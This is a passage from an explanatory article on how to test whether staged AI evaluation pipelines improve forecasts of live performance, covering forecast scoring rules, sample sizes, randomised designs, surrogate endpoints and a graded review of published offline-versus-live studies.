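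Monitoring also won't show what caused a good outcome unless the team has a fair comparison. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. The more frequent users may have been more motivated, and the organisation that commissioned the study hopes to run a randomised trial to find out.

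## What evidence would show that a pipeline narrows the gap

Teams that choose a full pipeline may also be more careful in other ways, just as the students who used Goblins most may have been more motivated. So comparing them with teams that skip stages can't show what the stages achieved.

A high score at every stage shows only that the system passed the tests. The stages may all miss the same failures, and the system might have done just as well in live use with fewer tests. Finding more failures is also ambiguous. If the electricity supplier found 40 failures last year and 90 this year, its tests may have improved or its assistant may have got worse.

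A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the pipeline with everything else that changed. Suppose the supplier's live accuracy rises from 81% to 88% in the year it adds the later stages. Over the same year, a rival that keeps its old tests goes from 80% to 86%, because both companies switched to a better model. Based on the comparison with the rival, the pipeline accounts for about 1 point of the supplier's 7-point rise.

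The gap can also shrink because the team has fitted its test to past use, as when the supplier added 40 rebate questions to its benchmark. The harder benchmark may predict the next version's live accuracy better than the old one, but the supplier can only find out by running both and comparing their scores with that accuracy.

### Testing whether forecasts improve

To test the forecast sense of the claim, a team could do the following for each of its next several releases:

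1. Before the release, write down a forecast for each live measure and the dates on which the measurement will start and end.
2. Freeze the graders, and use the same ones on test replies and live replies.
3. Record what simpler methods predict, including "no change from last release" and the benchmark score minus the usual gap.
4. After the measurement period, have someone outside the team score all the forecasts.

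OpenAI's researchers followed much of this procedure in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. They fixed the measurement period in advance, from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, but they made their main forecasts after the release.

The "no change" baseline matters because most releases resemble the one before. If live accuracy usually moves by 2 points between releases, a team can forecast it to within about 2 points by predicting no change, without running any tests.

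The team also has to choose a scoring rule in advance. For accuracy, the average error in percentage points is easy to understand. For failure rates, OpenAI used a rule that measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the forecast failure rate, and *K* is the number of failures in *N* live replies. Suppose clerks check 300 replies and find 57 wrong, or 19%. A forecast of 19% has a loss of 146, and forecasts of 15% and 25% have losses of 148 and 149. A team that assumed its 96% benchmark score would hold in live use would forecast 4% and get a loss of 193. A team minimizes its expected loss under this rule by forecasting the rate it expects. However, common failures dominate the total. Forecasting half the true rate adds about ten times as much loss for a failure that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies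 as for one that occurs 10 times. A team that cares most about a rare, serious failure should score it separately.

To find out what each stage adds, the team makes one forecast from the benchmark alone, another from the benchmark and the simulated customers, and so on. These invented results are averages over 12 releases of the billing assistant:

| Evidence behind the forecast | Average error in live accuracy | Added cost per release |
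|---|---|---|
| Last release's live accuracy | 4.1 points | None |
| Benchmark, minus the usual gap | 3.8 | $40 |
| Benchmark and simulated customers | 2.6 | $900 |
| Benchmark, simulated customers and human signals | 2.5 | $30,000 |

The simulated customers improve the forecast a good deal, while the human stage hardly improves it. The human stage may still help predict something else, such as whether customers understand their bills. These results may depend on the order in which the stages were added, so the team should also try removing each stage from the complete pipeline. If removing the simulated customers raised the error only to 2.7, the two stages would be supplying much the same information.

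Each forecasting formula has to be fitted only to earlier releases. Otherwise, adding a stage will nearly always seem to help, because a formula with more inputs can fit old results more closely. Gevers and Daelemans followed this rule with model families in place of releases, but treated their results as descriptive because they had only six families. A team with six releases should be equally cautious.

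### How many comparisons a forecast study needs

In the final GPT-5.4 analysis, OpenAI's simulation was closer than the previous release's rates in 11 of 20 categories. If the two methods were equally good and the categories independent, the simulation would be closer in at least 11 about 41% of the time. It would have had to be closer in 15 to bring that probability below 5%. But even a method with a 70% chance of being closer in each category would reach 15 only 42% of the time, so a study of this size could easily miss a useful improvement.

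To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 70%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs roughly this many independent comparisons:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

Three releases with 20 categories each would give 60 comparisons, but they wouldn't be independent. If the simulator uses the wrong software for one release, many of that release's forecasts may be inaccurate. Suppose the results for any two categories in the same release have a correlation of 0.2. The 20 categories then count as only 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4.2, independent comparisons. The team would need about 12 releases to reach 47.

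Counting wins also ignores their size, which OpenAI's main test took into account. The test reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, about a million in all, to see how often chance would produce an average at least as favourable. This can detect an improvement with less data than counting wins, but it doesn't solve the problem of related categories.

### Testing whether users get a better system

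Testing whether a pipeline narrows the performance gap requires comparing full and reduced pipelines. A large software company could randomly assign half of its product teams to the full pipeline and the other half to a benchmark followed by a gradual rollout. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more careful teams all end up in one group, and both groups benefit equally from better models.

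There are several possible units of assignment:

| What the company assigns at random | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Each team can learn from its own failures | Few companies have enough teams |
| Products | Each customer group gets one pipeline's results | Products differ greatly, and one team may run several |
| Releases | One team can supply many | Fixes from a fully tested release carry over to the next |
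| The date on which each team starts | Every team eventually gets the full pipeline | The comparison ends when the last team starts |

Releases are a poor unit of assignment for testing feedback. If the supplier finds the improper credits during full testing of version 5, version 6 will include the fix even if it gets only the reduced tests. This *spillover* makes the two pipelines look more alike than they are. Teams can also share test questions, so the company might assign whole departments together, though that would leave fewer units to compare.

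A company that has already decided to adopt the pipeline can randomize when each team starts using it. It might move five randomly chosen teams to the pipeline each quarter and compare them with teams still waiting. Comparing teams within the same quarter keeps the effects of a new model or a busy season from being mistaken for the pipeline's. But if the pipeline needs a year of failures to build useful tests, the study may end too early to detect most of the benefit.

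The main outcomes should come from users. For the billing assistant, they could include the share of bills explained correctly, improper credits and the money customers save. Graders shouldn't know which pipeline each reply came from. The study should also record delays and spending. Most importantly, it should count all customers from the day of assignment, including those still using an old version. A strict pipeline may release only a few excellent versions while most customers wait months for a fix, and looking only at released versions would hide that delay.

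The number of teams is a serious obstacle. Suppose live accuracy varies between teams with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point improvement. It needs this many teams in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 4² ≈ 63

If accuracy before the study has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy afterwards, adjusting for it multiplies the number of teams needed by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which leaves about 23 per group. With four releases a year at the billing team's prices, the full pipeline would cost nearly $3 million for those 23 teams. The company could save most of that by giving every team the cheap stages and randomising only which teams get the human stage.

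If the reduced-pipeline teams may spend the money they save on improving their products, the study tests whether staging is a better use of that money than extra development. Otherwise, it tests only whether staging helps at all. A company deciding on its budget probably needs the first comparison.

It would be unethical to assign a medical chatbot to skip tests known to catch dangerous advice, so both groups should get those tests. The company can randomise a stage whose value is in real doubt, with a rule for stopping early if one group does much worse.

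A smaller study could randomise only the versions that one pipeline would release and the other would reject. Suppose a reduced pipeline would release 90 of 100 candidate versions, and a full one would release 80 of the same 90. The company could try the 10 that only the reduced pipeline would release on small random groups of customers, leaving out any versions with serious suspected faults. This would show whether the extra gates rejected the tested versions correctly, but it wouldn't measure the benefit of feedback.

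### How medicine validates a substitute outcome

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. They may want to judge a drug by whether it lowers blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. Blood pressure is then a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measure that stands in for the real outcome. Offline scores stand in for live results in the same way.

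In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed criteria for such a substitute. In the blood-pressure example, the drug must affect both blood pressure and strokes, and blood pressure must be related to strokes. The most demanding criterion is that the drug must affect strokes only through blood pressure, so patients with the same blood pressure should have strokes at the same rate whether or not they take the drug.

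Another approach is to compare effects across many trials, for example by checking whether the drugs that lower blood pressure most also prevent the most strokes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this idea to AI products by treating each past product change as a trial. For each change, a team needs the effect on the offline score and the effect on the live outcome, measured in a randomised live comparison.

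Schultzberg proves that a substitute can pass either test and fail the other. A drug might act only through blood pressure in every trial, but if the same drop prevents many strokes in one trial and none in the next, the size of the drop predicts the benefit poorly. Prentice's criteria are also hard to apply to offline scores because, unlike the comparison across changes, they require both measurements on the same person. The supplier's benchmark uses replies to 600 stored questions, while the live outcome is measured on different customers.

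The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in live effects that offline effects explain. Random error makes it look too small. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true R² is 0.6. Real differences make up 80% of the variation in the measured offline effects and 50% of the variation in the measured live effects, so the team would observe:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The team can correct for this by estimating the random error in each experiment and subtracting it from the total variation. More past experiments alone won't remove the bias.

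Combining different kinds of change can make offline gains look more closely related to live gains than they are. Suppose small prompt edits barely affect offline or live results, while new models greatly improve both. The combined data would show a strong relationship, even if offline and live gains were unrelated within each group. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined. A team should therefore define the kinds of change before analysing them, and shouldn't use a correlation across very different models to approve a small edit.

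A biased grader can reverse the result for an individual change. In Schultzberg's example, a new version raises the true share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%, but the grader is 3 points worse at recognising good replies in the new version's style, so the measured effect is −0.25 points. Testing more questions would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Even a fairly strong relationship would replace few live tests. With a true R² of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, Schultzberg's example rule releases 14% of changes and rejects 6% on offline evidence alone. The other 80% still need a live comparison. The team should also send a random sample of the automatic approvals to live tests. Otherwise, it could miss a breakdown in the relationship among the changes it approves without a test.

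### Published comparisons of offline and live results

The most detailed comparison concerns GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which offer edits as a programmer types. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 live A/B experiments. They report rank correlations separately for two phases of development, with 8 to 10 experiments behind nearly all of them. Some examples are:

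| Offline measure | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at completing several lines of code | Accepted characters still there after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| How often the model suggests nothing | Accepted characters still there after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
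| Ratio of estimated acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |

Models that scored well on the simulated sessions tended to have more suggestions dismissed, perhaps because they made more suggestions of every kind. A gate based on that score alone could have favoured models that interrupt people too often. The ratio in the last row looks more useful because models with higher ratios had fewer dismissals in both phases.

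None of these correlations was statistically significant after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the number they tested, and they say they have not established that the benchmarks predict future results. Even without that adjustment, a rank correlation across ten experiments has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The live measurements were also noisy. One model increased dismissals by 12%, give or take 12 percentage points. As Schultzberg's example shows, noise like this can hide a real relationship, so the results don't prove that the benchmarks are useless.

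The same model had 10% fewer dismissals than the existing system after the team also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, for example by not repeating ones people had ignored. Both differences were only just significant before adjustment. If they are real, no test of the model alone could have predicted both.

Other companies report stronger relationships. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes strategies for live business experiments. A separate language model scored the strategies offline, and its overall scores correlated with the live results at 0.67 (an R² of about 0.45). A strategy with a positive live effect had an 87% chance of scoring higher than one with a negative effect. Before relying on these scores, a company should check that they also predict live results among strategies of the same kind. The same caution applies to the correlation that Gupta and colleagues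 report for Nubank's card-delivery agents, because the later agents had tools that the first one lacked.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, deliberately varied offline metrics instead of relying on past releases. On the German shopping site OTTO, they used a single model to serve several test groups, each with different offline results, and found significant relationships between offline metrics and clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. Using one model removes many other differences between the groups, but the relationships might not hold for a completely new model.

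Schultzberg found almost no relationship between a language model's ratings of headlines and the share of people who clicked on them in 183 live tests from the news site Upworthy. The model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023. This is unsurprising, since a vague headline can attract clicks by making people curious. The offline score was precise but would be useless as a gate. Schultzberg's rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a live test.

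Some offline methods have not yet been checked against a live test. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) found that language models' preferences among sets of recommendations agreed with records of user behavior. The paper calls this agreement necessary but not sufficient, and says a live A/B test should come next.

### Grading the existing evidence

None of these studies randomly assigned teams, products or releases to a full or reduced pipeline. Qin and colleagues came closest, but they used a simulated robot arm. Raman and colleagues have not tested the staged procedure they propose.

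The grades below measure how strongly each study could support the claim that staging narrows the gap. A study can be excellent for its own purpose and still get a low grade.

| Study | Design | Sense of narrowing | Baseline | Independence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* | Forecasts fixed before anyone saw the results of one release | Forecast | Last release's rates; difficult prompts | Developer testing its own models | Moderate design; no clear gain over last release's rates |
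| Wilm and Normann | Live experiment with deliberately varied offline metrics | Forecast | Other test groups | Retailer and university researchers | Moderate for one stage |
| *A/B Agent* | Offline scores compared with live experiments | Forecast | Chance | A separate model did the scoring | Weak to moderate for one stage |
| Gong and colleagues | Five benchmarks compared with 20 live experiments | Forecast | Chance | Developer testing its own product | Weak; nothing significant after adjustment |
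| Gupta and colleagues | Offline and live results compared across agent versions | Forecast | First agent version | Company testing its own agents | Weak |
| Schultzberg | Offline ratings compared with 183 past headline tests | Forecast | Chance | Researcher outside the news site | Weak; the rating and the outcome measured different things |
| Qin and colleagues | Simulated upgrades with and without staging | Performance | Direct installation | Researchers testing their own method | Weak for live use |
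| Oxford medical trial | Random assignment of people to chatbots | Neither; it measured a gap | People without a chatbot | University researchers | None for staging |
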